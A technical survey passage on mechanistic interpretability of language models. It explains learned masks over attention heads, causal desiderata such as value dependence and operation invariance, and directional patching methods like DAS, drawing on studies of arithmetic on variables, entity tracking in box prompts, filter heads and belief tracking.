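During training, the model computes with mixtures of activations that no prompt produces. An equal mix of V's activations for x = 2 and x = 4 might represent 3, or it might not correspond to any number. The later layers are nonlinear, so half a patch need not have half the effect of a full one. The optimiser can therefore find a mixture that scores well for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role.

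Rounding removes the mixtures, but it can also break a mask that worked. In the example with two heads, a mask that patches each by 0.4 has w = 0.6 for both. Rounding sets both weights to 1, so the mask patches nothing and the answer no longer changes. If both weights were 0.4, rounding would set them to 0 and patch both heads completely, which is a stronger intervention than any the mask made in training. The concentrated solution still works after rounding, because its weights of 0.2 and 1 become 0 and 1. A penalty that pushes weights towards 0 and 1 therefore helps with rounding as well as with size. Davies and colleagues find that rounding typically has little effect on how well a mask satisfies the desiderata, and they attribute this to the penalty.

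A mask can also be applied without fractions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) learn masks over a network's individual weights, and they point out that a fractional mask could rescale these weights and so change the function the network computes. They run the network with only zeros and ones in the mask, but calculate the gradient as if the mask were continuous. This method, called the straight-through estimator, gives only an approximate gradient. Their final probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so converting them to a fixed mask was safe.

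*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) measured how close a relaxed search comes to the best set, using a problem small enough for exact search. The task was to find the fewest words that preserve a simple sentiment classifier's output on sentences of at most 25 words. The relaxed search found an optimal set for 33% of the sentences, while REINFORCE, which samples sets at random and reinforces the good ones, found one for 9%. Even when the relaxed search missed the optimum, it was often close, with an average F1 score of 81% for agreement with the exact solutions. The 33% does not carry over to LLaMA-13B, because a 25-word sentence has only about 34 million subsets, far fewer than 2^1640, and the penalty differs from ℓ0.5. But it is a reason not to assume that a learned mask is the smallest possible.

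### Earlier learned masks

Davies and colleagues cite Louizos and colleagues for their sparsity penalty, but Louizos and colleagues designed their method to make networks smaller and faster. It attaches a gate to each weight or group of weights, trains the gates and weights together, and deletes the weights whose gates close. To set a gate, the method draws a random number between 0 and 1, rescales it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many draws therefore land on exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with the gate's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce the expected number of open gates. Davies and colleagues instead use ordinary weights, clamping and the ℓ0.5 penalty.

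De Cao and colleagues used similar gates to explain a trained model instead of shrinking it. Their method, DiffMask, removes as many input words or hidden states as it can while keeping the output nearly the same, replacing each with a learned vector. It combines an invariance requirement with a sparsity objective and has no requirement of change. They show how this combination can fail on a toy task, where a model decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. Exact search for the smallest sufficient input always keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer, but the model had to count all the 8s and 1s. DiffMask avoids this failure by training a small network to predict from the model's hidden states which inputs it can drop, so that the prediction can't depend on what happens to work for one example.

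Csordás and colleagues turned the search to subtasks. They trained small networks to add and multiply, froze the weights, and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for addition. They zeroed the remaining weights, so the experiment shows which weights suffice for addition but not what information any of them carries. In another experiment, the networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers. With the weights needed for one pair removed, the networks still added the other with 92% to 100% accuracy, so they had learned the same operation twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two computations share weights depends more on whether they have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they are similar. Davies and colleagues look for components that addition and subtraction share, and in their prompts both operations read x from the same place, which favours sharing.

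Cao and colleagues masked the weights or neurons of BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained a small classifier on top to label parts of speech, among other tasks. If a sparse subnetwork performs the task well, they take this as evidence that BERT had already learned the relevant property. The masked BERT labelled 93.4% of words correctly, but in a control experiment, a mask and classifier trained on a network with entirely random weights still reached 71.5%. Some of the success therefore came from training the mask and classifier, which is a danger with learned masks in general. Davies and colleagues train no classifier and have only one weight per component, so their search has much less room to learn the task by itself.

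*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) is the closest forerunner. Its method searches for the few units in an LSTM, an older type of language model, that determine whether a verb is singular or plural. The loss is the probability of the verb form the model originally preferred, divided by the probability of the other form, so a low loss means that the intervention has flipped the choice. An added term discourages changes to the model's predictions elsewhere in the sentence. On average, five of the 1,300 units were enough to flip the verb in 88.8% of cases. This loss combined a required change with a required invariance before Davies and colleagues did.

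Causal desiderata changed the replacement values. In the LSTM experiment, the optimiser learns these values along with the mask and applies the same ones to every sentence. It can choose any values that push the verb towards the plural, including ones the units never take in normal use. With desiderata, the values come from a run on the alternate input. If one alternate input sets x to 4, the patch has to supply a 4, and if another sets x to 9, the same components have to supply a 9. The mask doesn't specify which value to insert, so it can succeed only by selecting components whose activations vary with x.

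The invariance requirement also became more specific. In the LSTM experiment, the intervention was meant to leave all other predictions unchanged. An invariance desideratum specifies one property that the components should not carry, such as the operation, and is tested with prompts that differ in that property.

Later researchers have applied learned masks to other units. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a family of methods that learn masks over the connections between components. Mueller and colleagues use the name "desiderata-based masking" for a version that selects dimensions or learned features of a single vector, using targets from a high-level causal model.

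## Finding the heads that copy variable values in LLaMA-13B

Davies and colleagues looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that copy the value of x to the last token before the model computes the answer, whatever the operation is.

The search used the two desiderata from the arithmetic example. Value Dependence requires that patching from a prompt with a different x produce that prompt's answer. Operation Invariance requires that patching from a prompt with the other operation leave the answer unchanged.

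### The problems and the scoring

Davies and colleagues searched 1,640 components (40 attention heads and one MLP in each layer) and patched only what each component adds to the residual stream at the last token. The variables had two-digit values, and both desiderata used addition and subtraction. There were 90 training and 90 test examples in all, and λ was 0.03.

They scored only the first digit of the model's answer. A mask could do well by always pushing the model towards one common digit, so they drew the first digit of the expected answer uniformly from 1 to 9.

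Scoring on the first digit is lenient. Suppose the original prompt has x = 23 and y = 41, and the alternate has x = 57, so the target is 98. If the patch transferred only the tens digit of the new x, the model would add 53 and 41 and output 94, which also passes. A high score therefore shows that the patch transfers the rough size of x, but not necessarily its exact value.

### Accuracy with one desideratum and with two

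The table gives the share of held-out problems on which the model's first digit matched the target. The last two columns give results for multiplication, which was not in the training data for either desideratum.

| Patched components | Value Dependence (+, −) | Operation Invariance (+, −) | Value Dependence (×) | Operation Invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
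| Ten found with Value Dependence alone | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten found with both desiderata | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With no components patched, the model answers the original prompt. That answer is the target for Operation Invariance, so 91% is the model's ordinary accuracy on these problems. For Value Dependence, the target is the alternate prompt's answer. The model receives no information from that prompt, so it can match the target only by coincidence, mostly when the two answers start with the same digit. With nine equally likely digits, this should happen about 11% of the time. Davies and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from how they define accuracy.

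A patch that changes nothing scores 91% on Operation Invariance, so the mask trained on both desiderata, which scores 82%, is 9 points below that baseline. The mask trained on Value Dependence alone scores 11%, about what we would expect from coincidence if patching always replaced the original answer.

Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of problems out of 45, so each test probably contained 45 problems. If so, the difference between 84% and 82% is a single problem, and a 95% confidence interval around 82% runs from about 69% to 91%. The 18% in the top row is eight problems, three more than expected, which could easily be chance. On Operation Invariance, the mask trained on both desiderata got 37 problems right and the mask trained on Value Dependence alone got 5, a difference much too large to be chance.

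The results on multiplication surprised Davies and colleagues, who take them as a sign that the ten components copy variable values before the model operates on them. The 84% on Value Dependence is weak evidence for this, because the other mask scored 82%. The Operation Invariance result is better evidence. When the alternate prompt used multiplication instead of addition, or the reverse, patching the ten components left the answer unchanged in 91% of cases, compared with only 13% for the other mask.

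These tests do not show that the components carry only x. As in the earlier example, a component that also copies y passes both tests when y is the same in the original and alternate prompts.

### Nine middle-layer heads or ten MLPs

The search with both desiderata returned MLP 27 and nine heads: head 11 in layer 11, heads 0 and 7 in layer 12, heads 11 and 25 in layer 15, head 17 in layer 17, heads 11 and 18 in layer 18, and head 20 in layer 19. Researchers usually put the layer first, so that 15.25 means head 25 in layer 15. The search with Value Dependence alone returned no heads, only MLPs 18, 27, 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33, 35 and 36. MLP 27 is the one component that both searches returned.

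Davies and colleagues suspect that these MLPs write the finished answer. The architecture is consistent with this, since an MLP cannot copy x from another token, and nine of the ten MLPs come after all nine heads, where they can use the values those heads have copied.

Experiments on other models support this interpretation of the late MLPs. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched activations in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, between pairs of arithmetic questions. When the questions had different results, patching the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token had a large effect. When the numbers differed but the result was the same, as in 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the effect of these MLPs fell sharply, as one would expect if they carry the result. The attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same,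 which suggests that attention carries the numbers to be added.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division of labour in Llama3-8B. A few heads each copy information from one number or operator to the last token. Classifiers trained on the residual stream could accurately predict the correct answer only at the last token and from layer 16 of 32 onwards. However, the questions in these experiments gave the numbers directly instead of as variables, so the results are better evidence of how models produce the answer than of how they look up a variable.

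The role of MLP 27 is unclear. It may convert the value of x into a form that later layers can use, or it may write part of the answer, in which case patching it would tend to harm Operation Invariance. One could remove it from the mask and rerun the tests, but Davies and colleagues report no results for the nine heads alone.

They varied the sparsity strength λ, and the masks with too few components to pass Value Dependence on addition and subtraction also scored poorly on multiplication. They think these masks leave out too many of the copying heads. On this view, several heads deliver x in parallel, so patching only some of them leaves the others supplying the old value. When they repeated the sweep with Value Dependence alone, no mask scored well on both tests, so a different λ would not have made that search succeed.

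Davies and colleagues presented the experiment at an ICML 2023 workshop as ongoing work and a proof of concept. They tested one model on one family of prompts and left comparisons with other ways of locating components, such as ACDC, for later. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a small set of components with the required effects, but not that it is better or faster than the alternatives.

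### Looking up a variable without doing arithmetic

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on variable binding (associating a variable with its value), which let them follow the mechanism as it formed. Their model has 12 layers of 8 heads and 37.8 million parameters, making it more than 300 times smaller than LLaMA-13B. Each program contains 16 assignments, followed by a query for the value of one variable. If the program includes b = 8, q = b and z = q, the model has to follow three assignments to find that z is 8. Programs require up to four such steps and also contain irrelevant assignments.

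Training went through three phases. At first the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12% of programs right. It then reached 56% with a shortcut, answering with the number on the first line of the program or sometimes the one on the second. In the last phase it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%. Accuracy followed the same pattern in all six training runs, each with a different random seed.

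To find the components involved, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the end of the chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original one. A patch succeeded if it made the model output the new number. For programs with the answer below the second line, head 6.5, and to a lesser extent head 7.7, moved the number over the first step of the chain. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 moved it further, and three heads in layer 11 moved it to the last token.

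In Wu and colleagues' experiment, as in LLaMA-13B, a few heads seem to do most of the fetching, although the sparsity penalty used on LLaMA-13B would have favoured a small set anyway. Unlike the LLaMA-13B task, theirs requires no arithmetic, so the variable's value is itself the answer. They therefore did not need to separate heads that carry the value from components that carry the result, and we cannot tell from their experiment whether the heads in LLaMA-13B carry x or something computed from it.

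The model still used the shortcut at the end of training. When the answer is on the first line, the earliest layers usually copy the number straight to the last token, and following the chain overrides this route only when the shortcut would be wrong. The two routes generalise differently. Accuracy on first-line answers dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, while accuracy on answers further down stayed high for programs of up to 25 lines and for chains of up to 13 steps.

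So a single model can perform the same subtask with different components, depending on where the value appears in the prompt. If LLaMA-13B does something similar, a search using one prompt layout could find the heads for that layout and miss others. The multiplication tests do not address this, because they change the operation but not the layout.

Wu and colleagues also found 10 directions in the residual stream that predict the number on a line and 26 that predict the variable's name. They then swapped one group at a time between programs, which succeeded in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. Names and numbers can therefore occupy different parts of the same vector, and a mask that patches the whole vector would transfer both.

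### Fetching first, adding afterwards

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, added the arithmetic. Their transformer has two layers with one head each, and they trained it on problems such as f + 19 after the assignment f = 17. The sums are modulo 59, meaning that the answer is the remainder after division by 59. The trained network solves a problem with variables in three steps:

1. The head in layer 1 copies each variable's name to the position of the number assigned to it. It also copies the names in the sum to the last token.
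2. The head in layer 2 matches the names at the last token with those attached to the numbers, and fetches the matching numbers.
3. The MLP in layer 2 adds the numbers.

The same MLP adds numbers that the prompt states directly. Exoo and colleagues checked this by computing what the layer 2 head would output for every pair of numbers and passing it straight to the MLP. The MLP gave the right sum for 99.94% of pairs.

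Davies and colleagues hypothesised this order of events for LLaMA-13B. However, Exoo and colleagues had removed the MLP from layer 1, so the only MLP left comes after both heads. This largely forced the network to fetch first and add afterwards. LLaMA-13B has an MLP in every layer, so it doesn't have this constraint.

In this small network, the fetching at the last token depends on work done earlier, at the positions of the numbers. A search like the one in LLaMA-13B would miss that earlier work because it patches only at the last token. It would also miss a head that brings the name "x" to the last token, because the name is the same in the original and alternate prompts, so patching the head has no effect. In related work described by Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large pretrained model they studied in the Pythia and LLaMA families attaches matching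 vectors to an entity and its attribute, and so records which belongs to which.

Arithmetic on variables seems to require more information exchange between tokens than arithmetic on written-out numbers. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) restricted Llama-3-8B so that, in roughly the first half of the layers, tokens exchange no information about the particular numbers. The last token can then read from the other tokens in only two layers, after which it must finish the calculation alone. Of the problems that the full model solved, the restricted model solved 85% of additions and 99% of subtractions when the prompt stated the calculation directly. When the prompt was a line of Python that assigned the numbers to a and b and printed a + b or a − b, it solved only 0.1% of additions and 2% of subtractions.

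Short word problems about cookies failed almost as completely, so the difficulty is not specific to variables. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that such prompts need additional components but do not identify them. The model may first copy each number to the place where its variable appears in the sum, and only then to the last token. In that case, the nine heads in LLaMA-13B would perform only the final step of the lookup.

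## Separating object, label and position heads in entity tracking

Davies and colleagues searched a whole model for the components with one role. Researchers can also use desiderata to work out what each part of a circuit does after finding the circuit by other means. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for entity tracking, which means keeping track of which things in a text have which properties. They wanted to know why fine-tuning a model (training it further) on arithmetic makes it better at entity tracking, which involves no arithmetic.

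### The box task and the 72-head circuit

Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should answer "apple". The description mentions each object before its box, so the model can't answer by finding the earlier "Box F" and copying what followed it. Llama-7B answers 66% of the prompts correctly, compared with 14% for picking one of the seven objects at random.

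Prakash and colleagues found the circuit with path patching, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. Path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off, so they kept 90 and then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. This left 72 heads in four groups, which pass information along in this order:

1. The 5 heads of group D act at the earlier mention of the box in question (the F after "apple"). They collect information about that part of the description.
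2. The 20 heads of group C act at the box's label in the question, and bring this information there.
3. The 7 heads of group B move it to the last token.
4. The 40 heads of group A, also at the last token, use it in their queries to find the right object, and copy the object.

A head counts once for each token position. Four heads belong to more than one group, so the circuit has 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024. The circuit also includes every MLP, because Prakash and colleagues were studying how information moves between tokens.

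With the outputs of all heads outside the circuit replaced by averages, the model still answered 66% of the prompts correctly, the same share as the full model. The circuit's faithfulness, its accuracy divided by the full model's, is therefore 1.00. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

Path patching shows which heads affect which others, but not what information passes between them. Groups B and C could carry the box's label, the object itself, or something else that lets group A find the object.

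### One triple for each possible content

Prakash and colleagues wrote three desiderata to distinguish these possibilities. In their examples, shortened to three boxes, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X, so the model answers "document". The alternate prompts put a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and differ from one another only in the question. The table shows what the model should output for each kind of information the patched heads might carry.

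| Desideratum | Box in the alternate's question | Heads carry the object | Heads carry the label | Heads carry the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | B | cup (target) | unclear, no Box B in the original | pot |
| Label | Y | unclear, no Box Y in the alternate | pot (target) | unclear, no Box Y in the alternate |
| Position | C | computer | unclear, no Box C in the original | cross (target) |

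In the position triple, the original answer is "document" and the alternate answer is "computer", so neither run would have produced "cross". The patched model should output "cross" only if the heads carry something like "third" and later heads look up the third object in the original prompt.

The label triple also has a target that neither run would have produced, but the question in its alternate prompt is about a box not mentioned elsewhere in that prompt. The question therefore has no correct answer, and heads that carry the label on normal prompts may behave differently on this one. This makes a negative result for the label weaker evidence than a positive result for position.

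The object, label and position desiderata are all change desiderata. The object desideratum's target is the alternate's own answer, so only the sparsity penalty discourages patching every head that affects the answer.

### The heads that the masks selected

Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each group and each desideratum. They used 1,000 training examples and minimised

L = −(logit of the target) + λ Σ (1 − w), with λ = 0.01

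where w = 0 again means that a head is fully patched. The penalty is linear, unlike the ℓ0.5 penalty of Davies and colleagues. The table shows the selected heads, along with the accuracy that remains when a whole group is disabled in the full model or in the circuit.

| Group | Name | Selected heads | Full model without the group | Circuit without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Value fetchers | 40 of 40, for object | 19% | 0% |
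| B | Position transmitters | 5 of 7, for position | 23% | 2% |
| C | Position detectors | 14 of 20, for position | 4% | 2% |
| D | Structure readers | none of the three roles | 58% | 46% |

The position result surprised Prakash and colleagues, who had expected the heads to carry the label or the object. On their account, the model finds the right object's position in the list, passes that position to the last token, and only then fetches the object.

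The 40 out of 40 for group A is weak evidence about individual heads, because λ is so small that a head needs to raise the target's logit by only slightly more than 0.01 to stay in the set. The mask shows that group A as a whole carries the object, but some of its heads may contribute almost nothing.

Group D met none of the desiderata. Prakash and colleagues inspected its heads by hand, which desiderata are meant to replace, and named them "structure readers" because they attend mostly to tokens in their own part of the description. The researchers say that the function of these heads is still a mystery.

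Later work supports the grouping but casts some doubt on the labels of individual heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design and run experiments on each head of the circuit. Four of the original study's five authors also worked on this paper. The agent and a simpler system that ran no experiments of its own both identified several value fetchers that do not consistently behave as described. Haklay and colleagues also swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, since heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They summarised the results in a score from −1 to 1, which is positive when heads resemble their own group more than the nearest other group. The published groups scored 0.17 and random groups scored −0.24.

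### Missing heads and weak position effects

If the circuit were complete, disabling one of its groups of heads in both the circuit and the full model would leave the two with the same accuracy. The difference in accuracy is the incompleteness score, which is 19 points for group A, 21 for B, 2 for C and 12 for D. Some heads outside the circuit must therefore contribute to the task, or take over when the usual heads fail, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A faithfulness of 1.00 doesn't rule this out, because faithfulness is measured with all the circuit's heads working.

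Prakash and colleagues also tried to find out how the model represents position. They patched the position heads of group B from alternates with small changes in form, and checked whether the model still output the object at the expected position. It did so in 34% to 38% of cases with changes they regard as harmless, which were random text at the start or end, extra words between object and box, and different commas. The figure fell to 25% with an extra object and box at the start, 20% with mentions of other boxes before the correct one, and 18% with a statement that the object is not in the box. They speculate that the model counts pairs of objects and boxes from the start of the text, and also keeps track of how they are related.

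Even 38% is low for heads that are supposed to supply the position the model uses to find the object. Heads other than these five may still supply the original position. The model may also use something besides position.

### The same roles in fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then tested the circuit in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations, and Goat-7B on arithmetic using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. They trained the third, FLoat-7B, on the same arithmetic data without LoRA. Vicuna answers 67% of the box prompts correctly, and the two arithmetic models 82%.

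Without any adjustment, the Llama-7B circuit had a faithfulness of 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat. In Goat, the circuit's accuracy was 73%, higher than the full Llama-7B model's. Prakash and colleagues also patched the heads that the masks had selected in Llama-7B, and these heads had the same roles in all three fine-tuned models. This is a good test of the roles because the masks weren't trained on the fine-tuned models.

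They searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch and found 175 heads in each. They conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. However, these searches started with 200 heads instead of 90, so the circuits were likely to end up larger. The Goat circuit also reaches 77% in Llama-7B itself, compared with 66% for the 72-head circuit, so many of the additional heads were probably useful before any fine-tuning.

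Prakash and colleagues patched activations between models to find which step had improved. They ran the same prompt through Goat and Llama-7B and inserted the activations of one group of Goat's heads into Llama-7B. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama-7B's accuracy to Goat's level. But these heads carry the object, so patching them transfers Goat's answer whichever earlier step improved it. Patching the position transmitters is more informative because they act before the model fetches the object. This also improved accuracy substantially, which suggests that Goat passes on better information about position.

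### Pointers that the three desiderata could not detect

The position triple shows that the heads of groups B and C can determine which position the model attends to, but not that the model finds objects by position alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups of associated entities.

In one example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the alternate, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer. They considered three mechanisms, each of which predicts a different output:

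- A positional mechanism looks for the second pair, because Ann is second in the alternate. In the original, this gives "jam".
- A lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains Ann, which gives "ale".
- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself. The alternate's answer is "pie", and the original also contains "pie", so the model outputs it.

The reflexive prediction is also the alternate's own answer, so a patch that carried the finished answer would have the same effect as one that carried a pointer. To rule out that explanation, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used alternates whose answer, such as "cod", does not occur in the original. Patching at the same layer did not make the model output "cod", but patching one layer later did. The residual stream therefore holds a pointer at the first of these layers and the answer at the next.

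All three mechanisms affected the output. With 20 groups in the list, position determined the output when it pointed to the beginning or end, but in only about 20% of cases when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other outputs were entities close to the indicated position, which suggests that the position signal was imprecise there. A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted Gemma 2 2B's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all the entities as equally likely.

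Position works much better in short lists. The stories in Prakash and colleagues' 2025 study of beliefs contain only two characters and two drinks, which may be why a positional pointer could explain their results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider the evidence for position weaker in the 2024 study, which used seven boxes.

The box prompts make a reflexive pointer especially plausible. Attention only reads from earlier tokens, and "apple" comes before "Box F", so the stream at "apple" cannot contain the label. The model therefore can't find the object by searching for the label there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use the reflexive mechanism in this situation. When the answer came first in its group, dropping the reflexive term from their formula reduced the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while dropping the lexical term reduced it only to 0.94.

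None of the three desiderata can detect such a pointer. In the position triple, the alternate's answer is "computer", but the original contains no computer that the pointer could refer to. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the entities that the pointers refer to, the models used position instead. The position triple could therefore succeed even in a model that normally relies on a pointer to the object.

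A fourth triple would separate positions from pointers. Suppose the alternate puts the pot in its third box and asks about that box. Patching a position into the original should still give "cross", but patching a pointer should give "pot". Patching heads that carry the object itself would also give "pot", but the object desideratum can identify those heads. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test Llama-7B, so it remains open whether groups B and C carry pointers as well as positions.

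### Other subtasks studied with head masks

Several later studies also learn masks over heads, with different requirements. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), one mask makes a model more likely to report the position of an injected signal when no signal was injected, and another makes it less likely to report a signal that was. The masks select between 2.8% and 4.2% of the heads in three models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) looks for the heads and neurons behind particular facts, and requires that patching them not restore the model's answers about other facts, which is similar to an invariance desideratum.

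*Causal Head Gating* (2025) separates subtasks by weakening heads instead of patching them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a mask on five tasks so that the model could no longer infer a task from examples but could still follow written instructions. On a sixth task, accuracy fell to zero with examples but usually stayed well above zero with instructions. The two abilities therefore depend on partly different heads. But weakening heads, like zeroing or averaging their outputs, cannot show what information they carry.

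*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used a third-value target to study how Llama-70B picks an item from a list. Suppose the original prompt asks for the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and the alternate prompt asks for the fruit in a list that contains a cherry. The original answer is "scooter", the alternate answer is "cherry", and the target is "peach". The patched heads can produce "peach" only if they carry the criterion "is a fruit" and the model applies it to the original list.

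Sharma and colleagues first patched heads one at a time, but the effect was often too weak because other heads counteracted it. So they learned a mask over all the heads together, following Davies and colleagues. They patched only the heads' queries at the last token, which changes where the heads attend but leaves the keys and values from the list unchanged.

The search returned 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. Patching them made the target the model's preferred item in 86.3% of test cases, and patching 79 random heads never did. The heads are also necessary for the task. Disabling them reduced accuracy to 22.5% on prompts that the model normally answers correctly, while disabling random heads left it at 99.6%. Patching still worked in 80% of cases when the alternate list contained no item that met the criterion, so the heads can't simply be encoding an answer.

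Sharma and colleagues found these heads using types of object, but the heads worked almost as well for people's professions (83.6%). They were less effective for a landmark's country (57.6%) and a person's nationality (50.4%), and had almost no effect on finding a rhyming word (4.1%). The heads therefore seem to handle criteria based on meaning in general, but not on sound.

Patching the same heads had almost no effect when the question came before the list. In that order, the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that match. To test this, Sharma and colleagues replaced the activations at each item with those from a neutral text, which removes any marks. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last.

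## Searching over directions instead of whole components

After rounding, a mask over heads patches each head entirely or not at all. This is too coarse if a head's output carries several variables. For example, the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small indicate both which name is repeated and where it appears in the sentence. The residual stream carries even more variables. If it holds both x and y, patching the whole vector from a prompt with x = 4 and y = 2 produces 6, whereas changing x alone would produce 7.

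### Patching part of a vector

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product v·h gives the value of an activation h along v. A subspace patch takes the values along a few chosen directions from the alternate run and leaves everything else as it was:

h_new = P·h_alternate + (I − P)·h_original

P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the chosen directions, and I is the identity matrix. With P = I we get an ordinary patch of the whole vector, and with P = 0 we get no patch. For a single direction, the formula becomes

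h_new = h_original + (v·h_alternate − v·h_original) v

Suppose the vector has only two numbers, and the model stores x along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and y along (0.8, −0.6). With x = 2 and y = 3, the original activation is 2·(0.6, 0.8) + 3·(0.8, −0.6) = (3.6, −0.2). With x = 4 and y = 2, the alternate activation is (4.0, 2.0). To patch x alone, we add P·h_alternate = (2.4, 3.2) to (I − P)·h_original = (2.4, −1.8), which gives (4.8, 1.4). The table compares this with the other patches we could try.

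| What we patch | New vector | Value of x | Value of y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3.6, −0.2) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The first number | (4.0, −0.2) | 2.24 | 3.32 | 5.56 |
| The second number | (3.6, 2.0) | 3.76 | 1.68 | 5.44 |
| Both numbers | (4.0, 2.0) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The direction of x | (4.8, 1.4) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Only the last patch changes x without changing y. Each of the two numbers mixes x with y, so no choice of which numbers to patch can separate the variables. The example also relies on the two directions being at right angles. Otherwise, patching along the direction of x would also carry over part of the difference in y.

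### Selecting directions or learning them

One way to obtain P is to fix a list of candidate directions and learn a mask over them, as Davies and colleagues did with heads. Mueller and colleagues call this method desiderata-based masking (DBM). The simplest candidates are the standard dimensions, meaning the individual numbers in the vector. Others are computed from stored activations. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounts for the largest share of the activations' total squared length. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average activation.

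These methods choose directions without using the variable we are looking for. In the example, if x and y vary independently and by equal amounts, PCA does not favor (0.6, 0.8) over any other direction. Sparse autoencoders also provide candidates, but they have many more features than the vector has dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles and the formula with P does not apply. Instead, researchers encode both activations as features, swap the selected features, and decode the result.

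Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions. It starts with a fixed number of random directions at right angles to each other, patches along them, and compares the model's output with the target from a high-level causal model. Gradient descent then rotates the directions to improve the match. In the two-number example, DAS would start with directions at an arbitrary angle and rotate them until the sum came out as 7.

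*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two experiments. The variable in the first was whether two things are equal, and the variable in the second was lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). However, the directions for entailment could be split into smaller parts that represented the identities of the words. So a perfect alignment for a variable does not show that the network stores it as a single unit.

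DAS users have to choose how many directions to learn. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this choice with a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns a rotation of the whole vector and a soft boundary. The boundary is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that determines how many of the rotated dimensions belong to each variable.

Learning directions gives the optimiser many more parameters to adjust than learning a mask. For a 4,000-dimensional vector, a mask over the dimensions has 4,000 weights, while 100 learned directions have 400,000. DAS can therefore find variables that no fixed list of directions isolates, but it can also overfit a patch to the training prompts more easily.

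### Pointers in stories about beliefs

In a 2025 study of beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used a mask over singular vectors to look for the variables of a complete algorithm in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the original story, Bob's bottle holds beer and Carla's cup holds coffee, and the question is about Carla's belief.

In the proposed algorithm, each character, container and drink receives a number for its place in the story, first or second. The model stores the numbers for Bob and the bottle at the token "beer", and those for Carla and the cup at "coffee". Two lookups then produce the answer:

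1. The question about Carla and the cup creates a pointer with their numbers. The model finds the drink with matching numbers and fetches that drink's own number, "second".
2. The last token uses "second" as a pointer to find the second drink, and fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a lookback, because attention at a later token looks back to information stored at an earlier token for possible use.

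For each variable, they ran the algorithm on pairs of stories to obtain the targets. They collected 500 activations at the relevant token and computed the singular vectors. They then trained a mask over these directions, where a weight of 1 means that a direction is patched. They trained it on 80 pairs to maximise the target's logit, with a linear penalty on the number of patched directions, and used another 80 pairs for validation.

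Training lasted only 20 steps, one pass over 80 pairs in batches of four. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can move a weight by only about 0.2 in that many steps, so whether a direction ends up above 0.5 must depend partly on its starting weight. The validation pairs can show that the selected directions work, but longer training might have selected others.

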